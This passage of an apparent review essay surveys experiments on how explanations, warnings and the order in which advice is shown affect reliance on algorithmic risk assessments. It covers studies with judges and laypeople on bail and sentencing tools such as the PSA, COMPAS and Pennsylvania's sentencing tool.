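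A forecast is also only part of a bail decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested 2,140 laypeople on decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also made their decisions more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. The study compared people who saw a score with people who did not, so it does not show what effect adding reasons would have. It does mean that an explanation could improve a judge's forecast without improving her ruling.

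A more recent experiment, *From Text to Trust* (2025), tested how accurately participants predicted income and reoffending with a model's advice. Some also saw an analysis written by a language model, either all at once or in steps. On both tasks, the analysis made no significant difference to accuracy, to how often people followed wrong advice or to how often they rejected right advice. This supports the 2019 finding on accuracy with a newer and more fluent kind of explanation. The experiment also measured reliance separately for right and wrong advice, which the 2019 experiments did only indirectly.

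### More trust in everything

In some other tasks, explanations have changed behaviour considerably. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked groups of 80 Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with each person judging 20 reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a program was right 87% of the time. People who saw the program's predictions were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also saw shading on the ten words that counted most in each prediction were right 72.5% of the time.

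That looks like a success for explanations, but nearly all of it could have come from following the program more often. People who saw the shading followed 78.7% of its predictions. In 100 reviews the program is right about 87 times and wrong 13 times, so someone who followed 78.7% of predictions at random would be right in

13 + 0.787 × (87 − 13) = 71.2

of them, only slightly fewer than the actual 72.5. Working backwards from the two percentages, people with the shading must have followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. They could barely tell the two apart.

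Lai and Tan then tested an explanation with no content by shading the same number of words at random. People still followed 73.4% of predictions, significantly more than when they saw the prediction alone. The real shading had a larger effect, so people did take something from its content. But the accuracy figures imply that people who saw only the prediction followed it about 65% of the time, so random shading produced more than half of the real shading's effect. A court that measured only how much judges trusted a tool might therefore mistake a meaningless display for a useful one.

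More trust improved accuracy here because the program was much better than the people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this pattern in the earlier studies they reviewed, where explanations made people more accurate but the system alone would have done even better. They therefore designed experiments in which person and system were about equally good, so that participants could not do well simply by agreeing with the system.

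Their 1,626 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each worked on one of three tasks. In two of the tasks, they decided whether a beer or book review was positive, with help from a system that was right 84% of the time. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The system answered 65% of these correctly, and people working alone answered 67% correctly. The comparison group saw the system's answer and how confident it was. Other groups of about 100 people also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

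Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with the system's highlighting. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw reasons for the system's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages. The authority view predicts this pattern, which was visible because the people and the system were about equally accurate.

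The LSAT explanations were a particularly hard test because the arguments for wrong answers were designed to sound as good as those for correct ones. One of the researchers condensed explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. Automated explanations may be less polished, but a bail report that correctly lists two missed hearings can be just as convincing, regardless of why the defendant missed them.

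Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for two answers instead of one. When the system was unsure, this made people less likely to follow it but did not significantly improve their accuracy, possibly because people who doubted the system's answer could not always work out a better one.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people followed a model's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutrally worded explanation. The wording meant to be most persuasive had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A court that shows judges neutral explanations could therefore increase their reliance on a model without intending to.

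Professionals may respond differently, but there is less evidence about them. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 clinicians written descriptions of patients with depression. Some descriptions came with a recommended treatment and one of several forms of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it agreed with a consensus of specialists, a standard of correctness that judges forecasting an arrest lack. Despite their training, the clinicians were not significantly more accurate with the recommendations than when deciding alone.

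### Confidence without accuracy

People may become surer of a decision without changing it. Cohen and colleagues tested this with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a pattern. The students first answered alone, then saw a system's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced that answer. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

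| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the system's answer made the students more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. In cases where the students had at first disagreed with the system, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation when the system was wrong. When the system was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could easily be chance.

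If judges respond in the same way, reasons could make them less willing to reconsider a ruling without changing the ruling itself. An evaluator who counted only changed decisions would miss this effect. But the study is small, and it may understate what explanations can do, because students who had already answered the same puzzle twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

### Where explanations have helped

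The main favourable evidence from earlier in the decade comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose account of when people bother to check underlies the rule *q* × *L* > *c*. Most earlier experiments had failed to find that explanations reduce over-reliance, and one proposed remedy was to force people to think before they could accept the advice. In the maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance without forcing people to think first, when they made the system's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. This result contradicts the claim that explanations only make people more trusting. It also accounts for many of the earlier failures, in which reading the explanation saved little work.

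The largest recent benefit of explanations comes from the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They randomly assigned 80 science and engineering students to four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions with a system that was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw explanations by ChatGPT, which had also supplied the answers, and another saw the human-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues.

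| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT's explanations, students followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice. These students were the only group to do better than the system's own 60%. Supporters of displayed reasons hope for this result. A general increase in trust could not have produced it, because students would then have corrected less of the wrong advice.

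The numbers behind it are small, though. Each group faced wrong advice 80 times, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% amounts to 38 corrections instead of 22. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. The advantage in overall accuracy is statistically well supported. The test result for corrections is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both outcomes, which may be a copying error.

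In 2020, the human-written explanations made Mechanical Turk workers worse at handling wrong advice, but students who saw the same material made somewhat more corrections than those who saw only the answer. The comparison groups differed, since the one in 2020 also saw the system's confidence, and the students may have been better at logic. Still, the explanations do not seem to be harmful in every case, and the harm may depend on whether readers can follow an argument well enough to find the flaw in it.

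*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller benefit from written explanations of advice from a system that combines several kinds of input. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. They did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice.

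If explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, they should have different effects on how people respond to each. The study tested for such a difference and found no significant one in either comparison. The gain is real, but it could have come partly from slightly more trust in a system that was usually right.

### Counting the studies

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis, gives a rough picture of the wider field up to 2025. It covers many kinds of intervention and classes seven results as positive for appropriate reliance, five as negative and six as showing no clear effect. The two most common forms of explanation, listing influential factors and showing similar examples, both showed no clear effect. Most of the interventions with positive results made people think harder, for instance by giving them a second opinion or making them consider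 the case themselves. One form of explanation, which sets out a deduction, also had a positive result.

This kind of count gives a small study as much weight as a large one and does not estimate the size of any effect, so it is much weaker evidence than a meta-analysis, which would combine the measurements. It also provides little information about professionals, because nearly all the studies tested novices and almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

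*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes two remedies for over-reliance. One gets people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and how reliable it is. Displayed reasons in court are mostly the second kind.

Showing people how certain a system is might be a simpler alternative to explaining its advice, but the evidence is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations did not significantly change reliance, while showing the system's certainty did. But in the LSAT experiment, students who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer, partly because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. A bail tool's risk score is already a probability, so a judge can't tell from the score how far to trust it.

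### Can the reader check the answer?

Whether an explanation helps or harms depends mostly on how easily the reader can check it. A drawn path through a maze is easy to check. A student can compare an argument with the wording of an LSAT question, though this takes some skill. A shaded word in a hotel review gives the reader almost nothing to check, since few people know whether liars use that word more often.

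Readers can also catch an error if they already know the answer. Bansal and colleagues found that when the system's advice was wrong, explaining its predicted answer made people less accurate on beer reviews but 5% more accurate on book reviews. They suggest that most people found the system's mistakes about books obvious and learned to rely on it less. Both tasks used the same kind of highlighting, so the difference probably came more from the errors than from the form of explanation.

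A third possibility is that the reader has information that the system lacks. The experiments on reviews, mazes and logic questions hardly test this, because everything needed for the answer was on the screen. The experiments on pretrial risk and loans hardly test it either. The borrowers' profiles contained exactly the facts that the model had used, and the defendants' profiles added only race and gender. Green and Chen's participants had no police report, court file or lawyer to question, so they couldn't have noticed if the tool had counted a dismissed charge as pending.

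| Task | Can the explanation settle the answer? | Could the reader know something the system doesn't? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Yes, if it is easy to follow | No | Less over-reliance |
| LSAT questions, 2026 | Partly | No | More corrections with ChatGPT's explanations |
| LSAT questions, 2020 | Partly | No | Worse decisions when the advice was wrong |
| Hotel reviews | No | Rarely | Much more trust, little better discrimination |
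| Visual puzzles, in stages | Hardly | No | More confidence, no gain in accuracy |
| Pretrial risk, laypeople | No | Only race and gender | No gain in accuracy |
| Pretrial risk, a judge in court | No | Often | Not tested by these experiments |

The two LSAT rows suggest that the first condition is not sufficient, because arguments that readers could in principle check improved their decisions in one experiment and harmed them in the other.

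### What this means for forecasts of reoffending

The forecast itself doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody can verify it on the day of the hearing. Judges also can't rely on errors being obvious, as they were with the book reviews. The laypeople in Green and Chen's experiments did worse than they would have by giving every defendant the same answer. Judges have far more experience, but most of those in the mid-Atlantic study also lowered accuracy when they overrode the algorithm. On this evidence, explanations are unlikely to help judges much in spotting a bad forecast based on correct facts.

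Judges can often check whether an algorithm's inputs are wrong by comparing them with the court file. The call workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied also had outside information, unlike Green and Chen's participants, and they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. But they saw no reasons for the scores, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would have helped them catch more errors.

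Missing information is harder to spot from an explanation. A list of five factors could lead a judge to ask what the tool left out, such as a hospital stay, but only if she takes the list to be everything the tool used and thinks about what is absent. She may instead feel that five relevant facts cover the case. The experiments with laypeople suggest that this second reaction is more likely, since even random shading made people more willing to accept an answer.

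An experiment could test these possibilities by giving participants a case file and the tool's report. Some reports would contain an input that the file contradicts, and others would omit an important fact from the file. Half of the participants would see the score with the reasons for it, and half would see only the score. If reasons help mainly by showing people what to check, they should help most when an input contradicts the file, less when a fact is missing, and little when every fact is correct but the forecast is poor.

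## What sitting judges did with explanations

The most direct evidence about judges comes from a small study without a control group. Yacoby and colleagues watched eight sitting state judges think aloud as they decided bail cases. Four came from a Mountain state and four from a south-western one. They had been on the bench for 3 to 26.5 years (mean 16.4), and all already used the PSA.

A short search for later studies, in English and mostly among preprints, found no controlled experiment in which judges saw explanations. It did not include separate searches for studies of magistrates or parole officials, so some may exist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention no such experiment with judges in their 2026 review, but they leave out the eight-judge study and say their review is not exhaustive.

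The researchers built the cases from 500 anonymised records from an Iowa county, selecting men charged with non-violent offences and giving them invented names, races and birth dates. A judge first saw the charge, the nine PSA answers, the risk scores and a recommendation from A to F, and chose one of those six options. The judge then clicked a button to see the counterfactual explanation and chose again. In video calls lasting about an hour, judges completed an average of 4.4 of the six cases each, or about 35 in total. The nine answers were on the screen from the start, so the study tested what counterfactuals add to a list of factors, not what reasons add to a bare recommendation.

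### One defendant and four hypothetical changes

The training example was Jay McGrath, an invented 23-year-old arrested for public intoxication. He had missed at least two hearings in the past two years and another before that. He also had a misdemeanour conviction and had previously been sentenced to incarceration. There were four ways to change his letter by changing only one answer.

The judges saw the letters below. The scores are calculated from the PSA's public points table. New Jersey's release grid, on which Yacoby and colleagues modeled their own, converts each pair of scores into the letter shown.

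| Change to McGrath's profile | Failure to appear | New arrest | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | D: a meeting every two weeks |
| One recent missed hearing, not two or more | 4 | 3 | B: a monthly phone call |
| No earlier sentence to incarceration | 5 | 3 | C: a monthly meeting |
| Aged 21 or 22 | 5 | 5 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge pending | 6 | 5 | F: no release |

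Other changes leave him at D. For example, a felony conviction would raise his new-arrest points from 5 to 6, but both totals give a score of 4. The missed hearing has a larger effect because it counts towards both scores. Without it, each score falls by one, and the grid puts him two levels lower. The judges saw only the letters, so they could not tell how much of a jump came from the statistics and how much from the policy choices in the grid.

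McGrath's birth date shows why such information might be useful. He had turned 23 a month before his arrest. If the police had arrested him five weeks earlier for the same offence, the tool would have recommended electronic monitoring or home detention. A judge who noticed this might reasonably give little weight to the difference between D and E.

### How the judges read the report

Before they saw any counterfactuals, the judges usually started with the seriousness of the charge and the violence flag, then looked through the nine answers for anything unusual. Several said they cared more about those answers than about the scores. But they used the list mainly as a summary of the defendant's record, and seldom to work out why the tool gave him those scores.

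The points table would have helped one judge, who saw a new-arrest score of 2 for a defendant who was 20 or younger and had no record. The judge objected that the defendant had only one charge, apparently mistaking the score for a count of charges. The score came from the defendant's age, since being under 23 adds two points and two points give a score of 2. The page didn't show this because it printed the nine answers without their weights.

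The judges also differed in how much they deferred to the tool. One claimed never to look at its recommendations in court and considered it invalid for domestic violence cases. Another accepted the recommendation when the scores were very low or very high, but went back to the individual factors when the scores were between 3 and 5. A third tended to follow the recommendation if it was close to the judge's own view, for the sake of consistency.

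The most worrying comment came from a judge who said they had been asked to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the PSA. This judge often deferred even when the conditions seemed demanding for the defendant. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, said the trainers told judges that the final decision was theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the recommendations if judges never followed them. By this account, the judge had heard a stronger instruction than the trainers gave. Displaying better reasons would not help much here, because the judge was not following the recommendations out of a belief that they were right.

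Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are uncertain evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study of bail hearings by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. The claim never to look at recommendations is also hard to reconcile with Albright's finding that they influenced bail decisions in Kentucky. Yacoby and colleagues add that judges who fear for their autonomy have a motive to play down a tool's influence.

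### Hypothetical changes taken for facts

All eight judges at first mistook the counterfactuals for new facts about the defendant. One judge, looking at a man who had missed two hearings, concluded that he had now missed only one. A hypothetical pending charge caused particular trouble because the judges wanted to know what the charge was. The PSA adds the same points for a pending shoplifting charge as for a pending assault charge, but a judge would treat the two very differently.

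Some explanations listed changes in both directions, which made no sense if the changes were real. One judge asked whether the defendant was the "less" one or the "more" one. Another was "at an impasse" because the screen showed two sets of changes and only one question to answer.

All the judges had passed a three-question comprehension test before starting. One question was whether the tool would rate McGrath as less risky if he had missed only one recent hearing. Every judge answered two of the questions correctly at the first attempt, and half needed a second attempt at the other. But the questions described the changes as hypothetical, so a judge could find the right answer on the screen without knowing what the information was for. A court that tested its judges in the same way could easily conclude that they understood the explanations when they did not.

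Yacoby and colleagues warn that if a judge made this misreading in a real hearing, and detained someone because of a conviction that existed only in a counterfactual, the judge would probably violate that person's right to due process. A list of factors does not carry this risk, since every line on it is supposed to be true. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice thought a company might give a customer a similar explanation. The danger would be smaller there because the customer knows her own history.

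After the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges generally ignored the counterfactuals and kept their original decisions. One asked why something that had not happened should affect the decision. The researchers had wanted to find out whether the judges would treat the hypothetical changes as evidence of how stable the recommendation was, but the judges did not.

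The first four judges had learned what a counterfactual explanation was but not how to use one, because the researchers did not want to influence them. For the other four, the researchers added a live presentation that covered practical uses. If a defendant was close to his 23rd birthday, for example, a judge could see what the tool would recommend if he were just under or just over 23. If he had a good excuse for a missed hearing, she could see what the tool would recommend if the missed hearing were not counted. These judges asked more questions, and nearly all of them explained the counterfactuals well in their own words, but they behaved like the first four when they reached the cases.

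### Two unusual reactions

One judge could imagine using the explanations. If a single factor were enough to move the recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, this judge would want to know why the PSA was so sensitive and would probably change the decision. The researchers had hoped for this sort of doubt, but the judge's first worry was that the original recommendation might not be restrictive enough. Sensitivity alone doesn't justify that worry, because it gives equal reason to doubt the harsher recommendation. A judge who reasoned this way could impose stricter conditions on a defendant because of something the defendant had not done.

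The same judge also suggested a better use for explanations. If one showed that a hearing missed more than two years ago had changed the recommendation, a judge at a real hearing could ask the lawyers about it and might learn that the defendant has since been through treatment and turned his life around. This is close to the benefit expected by people who think reasons will expose errors, although here the missed hearing is correctly recorded and the useful information comes from the lawyers. The judge was describing a hypothetical case, however, and the counterfactuals did not change any decisions in the study.

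Another judge said that, on learning the changes were hypothetical, they would have kept the same decision and been "more firmly convinced" that it was right. The students in Cohen and colleagues' study similarly became more confident after an explanation without becoming more accurate. But this is only one judge's remark, and the judge may have felt surer simply from having considered the same case twice.

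### Is legal training the cause?

Yacoby and colleagues blame legal training, which teaches lawyers to imagine a defendant acting differently, not one with a different age or record. This is plausible, but one of their own examples counts against it. In an employment discrimination case, a judge may ask whether a manager would still have dismissed a worker of a different race. The judge is then imagining a change to something the worker could not have changed, in order to test the manager's reasoning. A counterfactual explanation of the PSA has the same structure, with the tool in the manager's place. Judges can evidently reason this way when they have to assess the manager's decision, but at a bail hearing they have been asked to assess the defendant, not the tool.

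The design of the screen may also have contributed. It presented the counterfactuals as additional information, and the judges then had to decide again about the same defendant. People who are asked the same question twice, with new information in between, will naturally assume that the information is relevant. The researchers accept that a different layout or more thorough training might have changed the judges' behaviour. They could have separated the two causes by giving the same screens to experienced professionals without legal training.

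They also suggest letting the judge ask the questions. If she learned that McGrath had been in hospital on the day of one missed hearing, she could remove that absence and see the recommendation fall from D to B. She would then start from a fact about the actual defendant, as these judges preferred to do.

But B might not be the right recommendation for him. The PSA's weights come from records of people's missed hearings. If those records include people with good excuses, the risk for someone with two missed hearings already reflects some of those excuses. People with one recorded absence may also differ in other ways from a man who has two, one of them excused. From the new letter, the judge would learn how the tool treats a different record, which is only a rough guide to how she should treat this one.

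### How much eight judges can establish

The agreement between the judges is striking, but a sample of eight could easily miss a sizeable minority. If 30% of all judges would change a decision after seeing counterfactuals, the chance that a random group of eight would include none of them is

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. The sample was not random either, because the researchers recruited judges directly and through other participants. Those who agree to spend an hour discussing a risk tool may be unusually interested in it, or have unusually firm opinions about it.

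Every judge saw the explanation after announcing a decision aloud to researchers, and some may have been reluctant to reverse themselves in front of them. A control group given some other prompt to reconsider would have shown how often judges change their minds at that stage for any reason. The judges had also used the PSA for years without counterfactuals and may have settled into a routine that new judges would not have.

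The study can't show whether counterfactuals help judges tell right advice from wrong, because the defendants were invented and had no outcomes, and the researchers planted no errors for the judges to find. Ignoring the counterfactuals may have been sensible. A judge who based her decision on the charge and the record, and gave the recommendation little weight, had no reason to change her decision when she learned that the recommendation could easily have been different.

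The result therefore supports the view that reasons change little, but only for one kind of explanation. It is weaker evidence about a list of weights, which might have corrected the judge's misreading of the new-arrest score, and it provides no evidence about written rationales.

### Judges who were shown almost nothing

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, by contrast, gives judges neither reasons nor a score. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges there, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The tool, in use since July 2020, adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions, and classes the total as low, typical or high risk. The judge sees only a small box on the sentencing form, marked "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high and "NA" if it is typical.

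The "Additional Information" label is a recommendation to find out more about the offender, usually by ordering a presentence report. An earlier version showed the offender's risk score and how it compared with other offenders' scores. The commission removed both after receiving more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile. The remaining label is the same for the lowest-risk and highest-risk offenders, so a judge who knows that it comes from a risk tool may suspect danger even when the score is very low.

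Almost all the judges ignored the tool. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. The commission's own figures also show that the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool was introduced. Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed to take part probably knew more about risk tools than most, which makes their lack of interest stronger evidence that judges generally ignored the tool.

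More than half of the Pennsylvania judges would have preferred different information. Some wanted a plain risk category, or evidence about which sentences reduce reoffending. Others wanted to know how the tool had reached its result, and one said, "Show me the math." Given how the eight judges responded to counterfactuals, the fact that judges ask for explanations is weak evidence that they would use them. But the Pennsylvania judges who asked how the tool worked wanted the calculation itself, which counterfactuals reveal only indirectly. No one has tested whether the full calculation would have satisfied them.

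The lack of displayed reasons was probably not the main cause of the tool's failure. The tool was meant to influence when judges order presentence reports, and none of the judges interviewed wanted to change that habit. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, a delay that explaining the score would not have shortened. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks on the basis of a computer program.

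About half of the judges also worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity. They wanted to know about his job, his drug use and whether his offences were becoming more violent. Reasons based on the tool's inputs would include little of this. Judges in some counties already receive a more detailed assessment from the probation department, and one enthusiast for risk tools preferred it to the commission's. This suggests judges may value a tool more for the information it provides about the defendant than for the quality of its explanations.

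Pruss contrasts these findings with the way sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin explain resistance to algorithms. Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used crime-prediction software, and Christin studied prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk tool. People in both places feared that managers would use the technology to monitor them and restrict their discretion, and some stalled or corrupted the data in response. Displaying a tool's reasons would do little to calm that fear, and might increase it if the court also recorded whether judges followed those reasons.

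Some of the Pennsylvania judges resented limits on their discretion. Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, though none thought this applied to them. But the tool did not monitor them, and most wanted more data when sentencing, so Pruss puts more weight on how the courts introduced it. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training campaign, and all but two of the judges held some mistaken belief about the tool. One had a judicial training session running in the background during the interview. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form.

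## Whether warnings and the order of presentation help

Courts can also try to change how judges use a tool without explaining its output in each case. They can warn judges about the tool's limits, as Wisconsin has done since *State v. Loomis*, or have judges form their own view before they see the score. Both remedies are inexpensive, and a court can adopt them even if the company keeps its formula secret. Nearly all the experiments on these remedies have tested laypeople.

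### Testing the Loomis warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 American laypeople with jury experience. Participants had a machine's prediction to help them estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend and decide whether to grant him bail. The defendants came from fifty past cases, and the researchers knew which of them had reoffended within two years.

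According to Max Planck Law's summary of the same name, the warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. People who read the warnings were also no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. The results were much the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

These participants had first decided without the machine's prediction, so they might have been reluctant to change their answers. But the warnings also had no effect on bail decisions among people who saw the prediction from the start.

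The researchers then tried stronger measures. Telling participants how their earlier decisions had turned out and paying them for correct ones had a small, weakly significant effect. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, people followed the advice significantly less. Unfortunately, they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. This may be because advice is most valuable when it contradicts a mistaken opinion, and a strong warning gives people an excuse to keep that opinion.

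A warning can change a judge's risk estimate without changing her decision if the estimate stays on the same side of her threshold. A judge who refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 60%. People may also treat estimating a risk and predicting an outcome as separate questions. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* that laypeople moved their risk estimates substantially towards a tool's figure but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions to match it. They often predicted that someone would be arrested again even though they had put the chance well below 50%. A court that judged a warning by its effect on risk estimates could therefore overestimate its effect on rulings.

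In a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, Vaccaro (2019) tested the Loomis caution about possible bias against minority offenders separately from the others. Three groups of 75 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether real defendants from Florida would commit another crime within two years.

| Source of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Participants with the profile only | 54.2% |
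| Participants with the profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Participants with the profile, score and caution | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

The differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance. The caution also made no significant difference to the problem it described. Seeing COMPAS scores made participants' predictions more favourable to white defendants relative to black ones, with or without the caution below the score. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution.

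In a separate experiment, Vaccaro lowered the COMPAS scores by three points for one group and raised them by three for another, keeping them within the ten-point scale. The first group's own risk ratings averaged 3.9 and the second group's 6.0. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so the ratings differed by at least a third as much as the scores. Vaccaro attributes this to anchoring, but unlike the dice in the sentencing experiment, the scores looked like real forecasts, so some participants may have followed them deliberately. Neither group saw a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have weakened the effect.

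### Less trust in good and bad advice alike

A warning has the same wording in every case, so a judge who takes it seriously will probably trust all the advice a little less. The table shows the consequences for the two invented tools from before, one right in 70 of 100 cases and the other in 40. The judge's percentages are also invented.

| Effect of the warning | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions, better tool | Correct decisions, worse tool |
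|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 58 | 46 |
| Less trust in all advice | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Less trust, mostly in right advice | 50% | 60% | 47 | 44 |
| Less trust in wrong advice only | 70% | 50% | 64 | 58 |

If the judge's trust falls equally for right and wrong advice, she makes eight fewer correct decisions with the better tool and four more with the worse one. In the third row, which has the same pattern as Engel and Grgić-Hlača's strongest warnings, she does worse with either tool. Courts want the result in the fourth row, but she can achieve it only if something helps her recognise the wrong advice.

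Warnings that name a type of case, as the PSA's guidance does for domestic violence, could help judges decide when to discount a tool's output. A judge who has read that guidance can discount a missing violence flag in domestic violence cases and trust it as before in others. The Loomis caution about minority offenders also names a group, but it doesn't indicate how much to adjust the score.

A warning costs almost nothing to print. Its main cost is the good advice that judges reject because of it.

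### Deciding before seeing the advice

A court worried about anchoring can hide the tool's score until the judge has recorded her own estimate. In Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, laypeople who made a forecast before seeing the tool's percentage forecast slightly more accurately than those who saw it immediately. The benefit depends on whether people keep a good first estimate when the tool's advice is bad.

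Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with deliberate errors. They modelled their screens on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons to rate inmates' risk of reoffending, but asked participants about guilt instead of future crime. In the first experiment, 150 laypeople from Spain read three cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

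One group judged each case before seeing the rating, and the other judged it afterwards. When the rating was on the screen, everyone had to confirm it or change it to high, medium or low. The table shows how many people agreed with the witness statements in the third case.

| Order | Own judgment, rating not on screen | Decision with the wrong rating on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first (74 people) | 66.2% | 43.2% |
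| Saw the rating first (76 people) | 36.8% | 34.2% |

People who judged first made much better judgments of their own, but most of that advantage disappeared when they saw the wrong rating. The number of correct answers in that group fell from 49 to 32, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's answer completely, which means that the other 32 who got the case wrong settled on "medium". A judge might compromise similarly, for example by ordering monitoring for someone she would otherwise have released without conditions.

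Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the rating. But judging first again did not improve the decisions people made once they had seen the rating. Of those who judged first, 31.3% handled all three wrong ratings correctly, compared with 29.5% of the others.

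Buçinca and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Agudo and colleagues, got a better result. They asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, so that they could choose a similar dish with less. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had to answer before seeing it performed better and followed it less than people who saw it first, although neither group avoided over-reliance completely. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the problem themselves instead of quickly accepting an answer.

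The screen layout might explain part of the difference. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, even when they had just given their own answer. A court could instead keep the judge's answer as the default and ask whether the score gives her a reason to change it.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly by asking 531 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. For 25 of these offenders, about half of the workers saw the tool's estimate immediately, while the others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer. Those who answered first ended up closer to the tool's estimate, the opposite of what would be expected if seeing it early anchored people. The two groups' predictions were about equally accurate.

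This is compatible with Vaccaro's finding that altered scores changed people's ratings. A number can influence people whenever it appears, so delaying it may not protect them. Asking people for a second answer right after showing them the tool's figure may even suggest that they should change their first answer.

Green and Chen's own data also make deciding first look less effective as a safeguard. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined the forecasts of people who had answered before seeing the tool's figure. The first answer was more accurate than the tool's in 36% of cases, but people made 32% of those answers worse after seeing the tool's figure.

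Regular use of a tool may also change the answers people give before they see its estimate. In a new experiment, Noti and Chen found that people who always saw the tool's estimate after answering began to imitate it in their later first answers. People who never saw the tool's estimates predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than their average forecast. The tool never predicted zero, and within 50 cases the people who always saw its estimates had almost stopped predicting it too. A judge who has used the PSA for years may therefore no longer have a fully independent first opinion for a court to record.

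Deciding first also takes time. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants who had to answer first for 25 of 40 offenders took an average of 14.9 minutes to assess all 40, compared with 11.4 minutes for participants who did not. That is about eight extra seconds for each of the 25, but the participants read only a short paragraph about each person and heard no arguments from lawyers.

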